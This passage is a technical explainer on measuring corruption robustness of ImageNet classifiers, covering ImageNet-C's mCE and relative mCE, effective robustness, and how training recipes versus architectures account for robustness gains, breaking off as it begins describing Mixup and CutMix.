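# Training recipes, effective robustness and the credit given to architecture for corruption robustness

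## Corruption error, training recipes and the question of credit

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, about 1.3 million for training and 50,000 for validation. A model's clean accuracy is the share of the validation images it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to performance on corrupted images, such as those that are grainy, out of focus or badly compressed. ResNet-50, the baseline in most papers, labels about 76% of the clean images correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones.

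Newer networks often lose less accuracy on corrupted images, but this may not be due to their architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and the operations they perform), which papers often credit. A new architecture usually comes with a new training method and higher clean accuracy, and either of these can lower the error on corrupted images on its own.

### ImageNet-C and its two measures

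The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 kinds of algorithmic corruption to the ImageNet validation images: three of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four of weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of each image. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions but allows extra training sets, other distortions and standard augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and mirroring). It leaves the rest of the training to the investigator.

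Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, that is, the share of images for which the model's first choice of label is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that they chose as a yardstick:

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

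The average of the 15 values, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong on average over the severities. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 there, so it gets about 71% wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. It also makes one percentage point of error count for more on an easy corruption such as brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, than on impulse noise, where it is 92.3%.

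Hendrycks and Dietterich saw that mCE mixes two things. A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will tend to make fewer on slightly damaged ones too, even if damage hurts it just as much as it hurts any other network. So they defined a second measure, relative mCE, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{clean}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{AlexNet}_{s,c} - E^{AlexNet}_{clean}\right)}$$

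Gaussian noise shows how far the two can part. ResNet-50 goes from 23.9% error on clean images to about 71%, a rise of 47 points. AlexNet goes from 43.5% to 88.6%, a rise of 45. By corruption error ResNet-50 is a fifth better than AlexNet, and by relative corruption error (104) it is slightly worse. The same thing happens over the whole benchmark, as the results that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for six convolutional networks make plain:

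| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 23 points but relative mCE did not improve, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". The last two rows are exceptions. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but does better on both corruption measures. In an early example of crediting architecture for robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich pointed to the design of DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features from more layers or parallel paths. But in the same paper, a change in training alone lowered mCE almost as much as a change of architecture.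 Training ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images plus copies repainted in the style of other pictures lowered its mCE by 7.4 points, from 76.7 to 69.3, while replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50 lowered it by 8.5 points.

Relative mCE is a crude correction for clean accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random gets 99.9% of images wrong whether they are clean or corrupted, so its relative mCE is zero, a perfect score. That case is easy to spot, but weak networks can benefit to a lesser degree, since they have less accuracy to lose. Because relative mCE subtracts clean error from corrupted error, it also treats a ten-point drop from 60% accuracy the same as a ten-point drop from 80%, and its only reference is one old network, AlexNet. Effective robustness, a later correction, replaces both the subtraction and AlexNet with a line fitted to many ordinary models.

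### Two scales under one name

Published mCE figures for ResNet-50 differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7 for a model with a clean error of 23.9%. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a data augmentation method, reports 80.6 for a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean error. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports 57.9 for a ResNet-50 with a clean error of 23.1%.

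The first two figures use the same formula, so the 3.9-point gap between them comes from something else. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C. The two papers agree to within two points on the three kinds of noise but differ by eight or nine points on snow, fog, brightness and contrast. That looks more like a difference in how the two groups produced or processed the images than like chance variation between two training runs, though different weights could also produce it. The 3.9-point gap is large by the standards of the field. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for example, report a gain of 3.4 points over ResNet-50 for Multigrid networks, an architecture that handles several image scales at once. A paper that evaluated its own model on one pipeline and copied its baseline from the other could report a gain of that size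 where there was none.

Bai and colleagues label the column containing the 57.9 as mCE but print no formula, and the number makes little sense as an AlexNet-normalised figure. Their ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with no regularisation except weight decay. The best ResNet-50 in the AugMix comparison combined two methods designed to improve robustness and scored 64.9. If 57.9 were on the same scale, the network with ordinary training would have beaten the one designed for robustness by seven points.

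It does make sense as a plain mean error, the simple average of the error rate over all corruptions and severities. The description of Bai and colleagues' code, in the copy indexed as ecosyste.ms' *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, also supports that reading, since it mentions an "error rate" over the noise, blur, weather and digital categories but not AlexNet. Results for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about 22 million parameters, support it too. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports an mCE of 54.6 for DeiT-S at 79.9% clean accuracy, while Bai and colleagues report 42.8 at the same clean accuracy. The ratio is 0.78, and it is also 0.78 for the larger DeiT-B (48.5 against 38.0). AlexNet's own mean error over the 15 corruptions is 78.9%, based on the values in Hendrycks and Dietterich's appendix, so dividing by AlexNet's errors should produce a ratio of about this size.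 The case is strong, but only the evaluation code could settle the question completely.

Multiplying an mCE by 0.79 therefore gives only a rough estimate of the plain mean error, because mCE averages 15 ratios. Two models with the same plain error can differ in mCE if they fail on different corruptions.

| Source | Model | Printed figure | Scale | Rough value on the other scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
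| Hendrycks and Dietterich | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | mCE | 61 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 80.6 | mCE | 64 |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 57.9 | plain mean error | 73 |
| *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* | DeiT-S | 54.6 | mCE | 43 |
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S (300 epochs) | 42.8 | plain mean error | 54 |

From here on, mCE means only the AlexNet-normalised figure. Unnormalised figures, including all of Bai and colleagues' ImageNet-C results, are called mean error on corrupted images, whatever the source's label. The scale also affects the size of gaps, since a ten-point gap in mean error corresponds to nearly thirteen points of mCE.

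### Architectures and recipes

Most of the disputes over credit compare convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image and applies the same filter at every position, so each layer looks at local neighbourhoods and an object produces much the same response wherever it appears. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. It then updates every vector by mixing in information from all the others, an operation called self-attention, and learns which patches should attend to which. Very little about images is built into a vision transformer, so it has to learn from data what a convolutional network gets from its design. When trained only on ImageNet,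 it overfits unless the training includes strong augmentation.

This is a large part of why credit is hard to assign. Transformers were trained from the start with long schedules and heavy augmentation because they needed both, while convolutional networks were still trained with a shorter, simpler routine from the mid-2010s. The two families therefore differed in training almost as consistently as in architecture.

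A training recipe is everything about training other than the architecture and the dataset. A typical recipe specifies the number of epochs, the batch size, the image resolution, the optimiser (such as SGD, AdamW or LAMB), the learning rate and its schedule, and the loss function. It also specifies augmentations, such as random cropping, flipping, RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing, and regularisers, such as weight decay, label smoothing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation. Some recipes also average the weights over the course of training.

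Some papers draw the line between training and architecture differently from this definition. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) treats group normalisation, a kind of layer, as one of the training settings that affect robustness. Bai and colleagues discuss the activation function, the simple nonlinear function between layers, under training recipes. Both count as architecture here because they stay in the network after training.

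Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, put the problem of credit into one expression:

$$\text{accuracy}(\text{model}) = f(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{N})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the architecture, $\mathcal{T}$ the training recipe and $\mathcal{N}$ the measurement noise, in which they include the overfitting that comes from trying many settings and reporting the best. They wrote it about clean accuracy, but it holds just as well for error on corrupted images. Suppose a paper introduces architecture $\mathcal{A}_2$ with recipe $\mathcal{T}_2$ and compares it with an older $\mathcal{A}_1$ that had recipe $\mathcal{T}_1$. Leaving noise aside, the reported gap splits into two parts:

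$$f(\mathcal{A}_2,\mathcal{T}_2) - f(\mathcal{A}_1,\mathcal{T}_1) = \big[f(\mathcal{A}_2,\mathcal{T}_2) - f(\mathcal{A}_1,\mathcal{T}_2)\big] + \big[f(\mathcal{A}_1,\mathcal{T}_2) - f(\mathcal{A}_1,\mathcal{T}_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the architecture under the new recipe, and the second is what the new recipe does for the old architecture. Separating them requires $f(\mathcal{A}_1,\mathcal{T}_2)$, the old network under the new recipe, and that is the model nobody trained. (One could also split the gap through $f(\mathcal{A}_2,\mathcal{T}_1)$, and the answer may differ, because a recipe can suit one network better than another.)

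The second bracket can be large. Wightman and colleagues found published clean accuracies for ResNet-50 that ran from 75.2% to 79.5% on the same test images. The original recipe, 90 epochs of SGD, gives 75.3%, and the 300-epoch AdamW recipe from the DeiT transformers gives 78.4%. Their own longest recipe, at 600 epochs, reaches 80.4%, which is higher than the 78.3% usually quoted for ResNet-152, a network with three times as many layers. A paper that compared a new design with a ResNet-50 at 75.3% could therefore report a gain of five points that the old design would have matched with better training.

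### The early comparisons

The first studies of robustness in vision transformers appeared in 2021, and they often compared models trained in earlier work. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) studied adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that an attacker computes to fool a particular model. Under one common attack at a very small strength, the transformer ViT-B/16 kept 48.9% accuracy, while a hybrid that took its input from a ResNet kept 45.5%. Under a stronger set of attacks, the figures were 39.8% and 27.7%. They took this as a sign that convolutional features make a network easier to attack.

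Papers on corruption robustness often cite such results, but the inference is shaky. ImageNet-C measures average performance under damage that does not depend on the model, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the worst case. The two kinds of test can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, a DeiT was more robust than a ResNet of similar size when natural corruptions damaged some of the image patches, but much less robust when an attacker chose the damage.

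Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, measured plain accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities. They used already trained transformers from the paper that introduced them and already trained ResNets from an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, so their comparison of architectures also includes any difference between the two papers' training recipes. After pre-training on 300 million images, the transformers were more robust than the ResNets to most corruptions. They conclude that vision transformers are "at least as robust" as ResNets given enough pre-training data.

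Bai and colleagues objected that both studies by default compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of about 86 million, and that the two sides also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation, with little effort to find out what each difference contributed. The objection about recipes has some force, although Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe their ResNets as similarly trained. The objection about size is somewhat unfair to them, since they did compare models of similar size, with ResNets ranging from 23 million to 965 million parameters and transformers from 86 million to 632 million. Their result depended on the amount of pre-training data. With pre-training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, the transformers were less robust than ResNets of comparable size, and making the transformers bigger did not help. With about ten times as many images,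 most of the transformers were more robust than the ResNets.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that models that did better on clean images generally did better on corrupted ones. Some of the transformers' lead after large-scale pre-training may therefore come from their higher clean accuracy, an effect that relative mCE was meant to remove. Plots of accuracy on each benchmark cannot separate this effect from any robustness due to self-attention. Much of this literature credited self-attention anyway, as *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer* argues, largely because it is the most visible difference between the two families. That paper also objects to measuring a network's capacity only by its number of parameters, and to training both families in nearly the same way when this damages one of them. The second objection applies to the obvious remedy, which Bai and colleagues adopted.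 They trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S to nearly equal clean accuracy and then gave the ResNet the transformer's recipe.

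## Effective robustness as a correction for clean accuracy

Relative mCE corrects for clean accuracy by comparing each model with AlexNet alone. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) instead evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on an altered test set from clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that prediction.

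They motivate effective robustness with two imaginary models. The first has 80% clean accuracy and 75% on the altered test set, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second is one point better on the altered images, but it loses 14 points from its clean accuracy while the first loses only 5. Clean accuracy confounds this comparison, and the line is meant to remove its effect.

### Fitting the baseline line

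The procedure starts with the choice of baseline models. Taori and colleagues use 78 "standard models", from AlexNet to EfficientNet, that were not designed with robustness in mind and were trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set. The fit excludes their other models, which either have an explicit robustness intervention, such as special augmentation, or were trained on much more data.

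Next, both accuracies go through the logit transform, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

A straight line through raw accuracy percentages would eventually predict values above 100%, whereas the logit has no upper or lower limit. The logit also stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 95% to 96% counts for about four times as much as going from 76% to 77%. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the best linear fits.

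An ordinary linear regression on the transformed accuracies then gives a slope $w$ and an intercept $b$. Undoing the transform turns the line back into a predicted accuracy under shift, $\beta$, for any clean accuracy $x$:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$$

Write $acc_1(f)$ for the clean accuracy of model $f$ and $acc_2(f)$ for its accuracy under shift. Effective robustness is

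$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

The subtraction is in ordinary percentage points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line is logit(shifted) = logit(clean) − 1.3. A model with 76% clean accuracy has a clean logit of 1.153, so its predicted logit on corrupted images is −0.147, or 46.3% accuracy. At 80% clean accuracy, the logit is 1.386 and the predicted corrupted accuracy is 52.2%. If a new model raises clean accuracy from 76% to 80% and corrupted accuracy from 46.3% to 52.2%, it gains almost six points under corruption but no effective robustness. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 57% corrupted accuracy has an effective robustness of about 4.8 points.

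Simpler corrections would have credited the first of these two models. Its drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrinks from 29.7 to 27.8 points, so any measure based on the drop shows an improvement. The share of clean accuracy that survives corruption also rises, from 61% to 65%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025), a study of 40 speech models, uses a model's distance from the diagonal on which clean and shifted accuracy are equal. This distance is the drop divided by √2, so it shrinks too. The diagonal is a sensible ideal, but ordinary models move closer to it as they become more accurate, and only a fitted line accounts for this.

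Effective robustness has a blind spot of its own, which is that a model can score well on it by becoming worse. If an intervention lowers clean accuracy a great deal and corrupted accuracy a little, the model rises above the line although it is now less useful on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness. For a model $f'$ made by applying an intervention to $f$, it is

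$$\tau(f') = acc_2(f') - acc_2(f)$$

A useful intervention should have positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, shows why. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

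### From natural shifts to corruptions

Taori and colleagues built the tool for natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified photographs collected differently from the original ones. The line fits almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the procedure used for the ImageNet validation set ($r^2$ = 1.00). It fits well on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes (0.95), and less well on one of the video datasets (0.83). Humans had checked the labels of these test sets, so an ideal classifier should lose almost no accuracy on them. There is no such guarantee for images under the most severe blur or noise. Taori and colleagues also warn that for other shifts the baseline may follow a different trend, and may depend on things besides clean accuracy, "e.g., model architecture".

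Their results on corruptions suggest that the warning was needed. They report each model's average accuracy over 38 corruption settings, some of which are the same corruption computed in two ways, so the figures differ a little from ImageNet-C averages (ResNet-50 gets 41.6%, for example). They also give effective robustness on corruptions for three models, and this is enough to recover the baseline line. Subtracting the effective robustness from the corrupted accuracy gives predictions of 38.5%, 44.1% and 52.4% at clean accuracies of 72.7%, 75.8% and 79.9%. All three points lie on one line to within about 0.1 points:

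$$\text{logit}(\text{corrupted}) \approx 1.40 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{clean}) - 1.84$$

The next table applies this line to six standard models in two groups of nearly equal clean accuracy. The first four columns are Taori and colleagues' data, and the last is calculated from the recovered line.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on corruptions (calculated) |
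|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | +1.0 | 38.8 | +4.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | +0.5 | 35.0 | +1.1 |
| VGG-13 | 69.9 | −0.3 | 28.5 | −5.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 79.0 | −0.2 | 52.1 | +1.7 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 78.9 | −0.9 | 48.2 | −1.9 |
| FixResNet-50 | 79.0 | −0.7 | 43.3 | −7.2 |

The models in each group, none of which has a robustness intervention, are within about 1.3 points of each other on ImageNetV2 but up to ten points apart on corruptions. Taori and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture does not improve robustness much beyond what higher clean accuracy would predict. The data support that well for natural shifts. On corruptions, however, an ordinary model can easily be five points off the line, so an effective robustness of three or four points is not unusual.

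The models with interventions spread much further. Leaving aside adversarially trained models with low accuracy, two of the models with the highest effective robustness on corruptions are a ResNet-50 (+14.2) and a ResNeXt-101 (+13.2) trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment makes new training images by passing the originals through an image-to-image network whose weights and activations have been distorted. A ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions reached about the same level (+13.3). Heavy noise in training can give an even larger but less useful gain. One ResNet-50 trained with strong Gaussian noise has 53.1% clean and 34.9% corrupted accuracy, about 19 points above the recovered line. The same network trained without the noise gets 41.8% on corrupted images, so the noise-trained model's relative robustness is −6.8.

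These gains mostly do not extend beyond corruptions. Among the models outside the baseline set, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The ResNet-50 with an effective robustness of +14.2 points on corruptions has −0.1 on ImageNetV2. Training on one corruption did not help much with the others either. Effective robustness is therefore specific to the shift on which it is measured, and the corruption figure should not be used as a measure of robustness in general.

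### Why noise breaks the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used more than 3,000 trained models to test how far linear trends extend. They transformed accuracies with the probit instead of the logit. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The two transforms have a similar shape and usually give similar answers. If the invented line above had slope 1 on the probit scale and still passed through 46.3% at 76% clean accuracy, it would predict 51.7% instead of 52.2% at 80%. The model with 57% corrupted accuracy would then have an effective robustness of +5.3 instead of +4.8.

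Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, its corrupted version. The line fitted very well for new CIFAR-10 test sets ($R^2$ of 0.995 and 0.997) and for some corruptions, such as fog (0.990) and brightness (0.940). For Gaussian noise the $R^2$ was only 0.44.

Their explanation starts from a simple model in which the straight line can be derived. Take two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, and let the data in each class follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

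$$acc(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The probit of the accuracy is the fraction in the brackets, a ratio of signal to noise. Suppose the shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and also pushes the mean in a random direction independent of $\theta$. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the push hardly changes the ratio. The shift therefore multiplies the ratio by about $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier. On the probit scale, all classifiers then fall close to a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and Miller and colleagues prove that the deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

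This works because Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction, while real images vary much more in some directions than in others. In an invented example, one classifier relies on a direction with mean 1 and variance 1, and another on a direction with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both have a ratio of mean to standard deviation of 1, and therefore a clean accuracy of 84%. Adding noise with variance 0.25 lowers the first ratio to $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$, for an accuracy of 81%, and the second to $0.1/\sqrt{0.26} = 0.20$, for an accuracy of 58%. Clean accuracy cannot predict which result a classifier will get, because that depends on the features it uses.

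Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the covariance mismatch causes much of the problem, although the theory covers only linear classifiers on idealised data, and they do not claim that it explains the other corruptions. They also found that every corruption gives a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but did not explain why. The 0.44 is therefore too pessimistic for ImageNet models, though the table above still shows plenty of scatter.

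In their theoretical analysis, Miller and colleagues note that ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, provides effective robustness when the data vary more in some directions than others and the shift adds white noise. So even in the simplest setting, a training choice can move a model above the line with no change to the architecture. But in their experiments on shifts where the line fits tightly, such as a new CIFAR-10 test set and CIFAR-10-C fog, changes to regularisation, optimiser settings, model size and training duration only moved models along the line. Whether part of a training recipe provides effective robustness therefore depends on the corruption.

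A bad fit may have other causes. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that on datasets with spurious correlations, where an irrelevant feature correlates with the label, the relation between the two accuracies stays curved even after the probit transform. An average over 15 corruptions mixes those where the line fits well with those where it fits badly, so it makes sense to check the fit for each corruption before relying on the average.

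### What belongs in the baseline set

Whether a model counts as standard depends on what its designers intended. Taori and colleagues count a ResNet-50 with Mixup or CutMix as a robustness intervention and exclude it from the fit, but they count an EfficientNet with AutoAugment or RandAugment, which apply strong random distortions to the training images, as standard and include it. Researchers use all four augmentations to raise clean accuracy, and modern recipes for vision transformers combine several of them. Under this rule, most recent ImageNet models would fall outside the baseline.

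Even within the standard set, the training recipe can change effective robustness by about five points. EfficientNet-B7 has 84.3% clean and 62.8% corrupted accuracy with AutoAugment, and 84.7% and 69.1% with RandAugment. Relative to the recovered line, its effective robustness is about +0.1 with AutoAugment and +5.4 with RandAugment. The version with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that the list does treat as an intervention, has 68.9% corrupted accuracy, slightly less than the "standard" version with RandAugment.

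The choice of models in the fit also changes the effective robustness measured for every other model. The table below compares one network, the ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) with 79.0% clean and 52.1% corrupted accuracy, with four baselines. The second row uses the recovered line, and the other three use new logit fits to small groups of models in Taori and colleagues' data.

| Baseline set | Predicted corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness of the ResNeXt-101 |
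|---|---|---|
| Five plain ResNets, ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 | 48.2 | +3.9 |
| All 78 standard models | 50.3 | +1.7 |
| EfficientNet-B1 to B5 without AutoAugment | 49.9 | +2.2 |
| EfficientNet-B1 to B5 with AutoAugment | 51.5 | +0.5 |

The ResNeXt-101 shows a gain of nearly four points over plain ResNets but almost none over EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment. Someone who made only the first comparison could easily credit the gain to the architecture. The last two rows contain the same five architectures, so the 1.7-point difference between them comes from the recipe. Fits to five models are rough, and the exact values would change with a different selection, but the direction is what one would expect, since stronger recipes in the baseline make other models look less robust.

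Taori and colleagues put an error band around the line by refitting it 1,000 times to random resamples of the baseline models. The band shows how much the line depends on which individual models were in the collection, but not how the line would change if the collection contained a different kind of model.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) chose their baseline models differently in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They fitted their ImageNet line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, selecting models by training data rather than by purpose. For some artificial shifts, they trained a single vision transformer and fitted the line to its accuracy at different epochs. That line reflects one architecture and one recipe, so another model could depart from it because of any difference from that transformer. Neither choice is wrong, but effective robustness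 figures from papers with different baselines are not comparable, even when the papers use the same formula.

### Models with different training data

The line also assumes that clean accuracy means the same thing for every model, which can fail when models are trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares ImageNet models with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, trained on a collection of captioned photographs called YFCC-15M. When clean accuracy was measured on the ImageNet test set, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models on ImageNetV2 and seemed more robust. When it was measured on a test set made from YFCC images, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. In each case, the models that had not trained on data like the clean test set did worse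 on it, so the line predicted lower accuracy for them on ImageNetV2.

Their remedy is to control for both clean accuracies at once. If $x$ is accuracy on the first clean test set and $y$ accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes a plane:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x \text{logit}(x) + w_y \text{logit}(y) + b$$

On four natural shifts, CLIP models trained on another captioned dataset, LAION, had an average effective robustness of +5.96 points by the usual method and about zero by the new one. The new method also gave a much better fit, with the $R^2$ rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

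Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, acknowledge the result but keep ImageNet as the only clean test set, because they ask how well performance on ImageNet carries over to its variants. By that standard, most CLIP models are clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet, and they reach the same conclusion using the plain ratio of shifted to clean accuracy. Shi and colleagues instead ask whether the training method produced robustness that the training data do not account for, which is closer to the question of what deserves credit for robustness.

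This matters for the early comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks, some of which used models pre-trained on 300 million images. The benefit of such pre-training also depends on the shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pre-trained models and found that none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while some had a lot on a test set of sketches. They argue that pre-training helps when the test images contain something absent from the original training set. Many corruptions seem to fit that description, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-C.

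For models trained only on ImageNet, Shi and colleagues recommend using their method alongside the usual one, since the two sometimes rank models differently. They add that the training method should not change the training distribution much beyond basic augmentation, a condition that ImageNet-only comparisons may not fully meet. A network trained for 300 epochs on blended, cut-up and distorted images has arguably seen a different distribution from one trained on crops and mirror images. If so, some of its distance from the line is an effect of training data, introduced by the recipe.

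### Why the line cannot assign credit

Effective robustness belongs to a trained model, and a trained model is the product of an architecture $\mathcal{A}$ and a recipe $\mathcal{T}$. Written out in full, the definition is

$$\rho(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T}) = acc_2(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T}) - \beta(acc_1(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T}))$$

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under a distribution shift minus the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy. A positive value shows that something about the model other than its clean accuracy helps under that shift, but it could be the architecture, the data augmentation or both.

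Either the recipe or the architecture can do this alone. In the EfficientNet-B7 pair, the recipe adds about five points while the architecture stays fixed. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) instead varies the architecture by evaluating all the unique networks in NAS-Bench-201, a large catalogue of small networks. These networks share one training procedure, with random flips and crops as the only augmentation. On CIFAR-10-C, their ranking by clean accuracy is mostly uncorrelated with their rankings on the various corruptions. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because networks with almost equal accuracy can swap places by chance, but the recipe cannot be the cause.

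Taori and colleagues' data also allow a comparison that varies both. Each cell gives clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and effective robustness on corruptions. The effective robustness figures in the first results column are calculated from the recovered line.

| Architecture | Ordinary training | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 / 41.6 / −3.1 | 75.8 / 58.3 / +14.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | 79.3 / 49.7 / −1.4 | 79.9 / 65.6 / +13.2 |

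The ResNeXt-101 leads in corrupted accuracy by about eight points under ordinary training and seven under the augmented recipe. After the correction for clean accuracy, it leads by only 1.7 points under ordinary training and trails by 1.0 under the augmented recipe. The recipe adds 15 to 17 points of effective robustness to either network. These are single models from different research groups, which may have differed in more than the augmentation, and a gap of one or two points could be seed noise. But if only the top left and bottom right cells existed, as happens when a new architecture is introduced with a new recipe, effective robustness would rise by 16 points from one model to the other, and we could not tell from that comparison that the architecture contributed almost nothing.

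The correction can also take away credit that a recipe or an architecture deserves. Both affect clean accuracy, and the correction removes any gain under corruption that comes from higher clean accuracy. The best recipe of Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-50 from 75.3% to 80.4% on clean images. On the invented line used earlier, this would lift corrupted accuracy from 45.4% to 52.8% while effective robustness stayed at zero. That gain would matter to someone choosing a classifier for foggy roads. Effective robustness measures only the accuracy beyond what the line predicts, so it is best reported together with plain accuracy on corrupted images.

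The choice of baseline does not matter when two models have the same clean accuracy. The line predicts the same corrupted accuracy for both, whichever models were used to fit it, so the difference in their effective robustness equals the difference in their corrupted accuracy. This makes pairs with equal clean accuracy especially useful, such as the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S that Bai and colleagues trained. But the training recipe can still differ between the two models, and augmentation is the part of the recipe that has changed corruption error the most.

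## How Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and AugMix change corruption error

AugMix (2019) was designed specifically for robustness, while Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment are used in training recipes mainly to raise clean accuracy. Several groups have trained the same architecture with and without these augmentations, and their results show how much of a new model's lower corruption error could come from augmentation alone.

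### What each procedure does

Mixup and CutMix both combine two training images and their labels. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, describe the two methods with one pair of equations. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the images, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be their labels, written as lists with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class:

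$$\tilde{x} = B \odot x_1 + (1 - B) \odot x_2 \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2$$

$B$ is a mask with one value per pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

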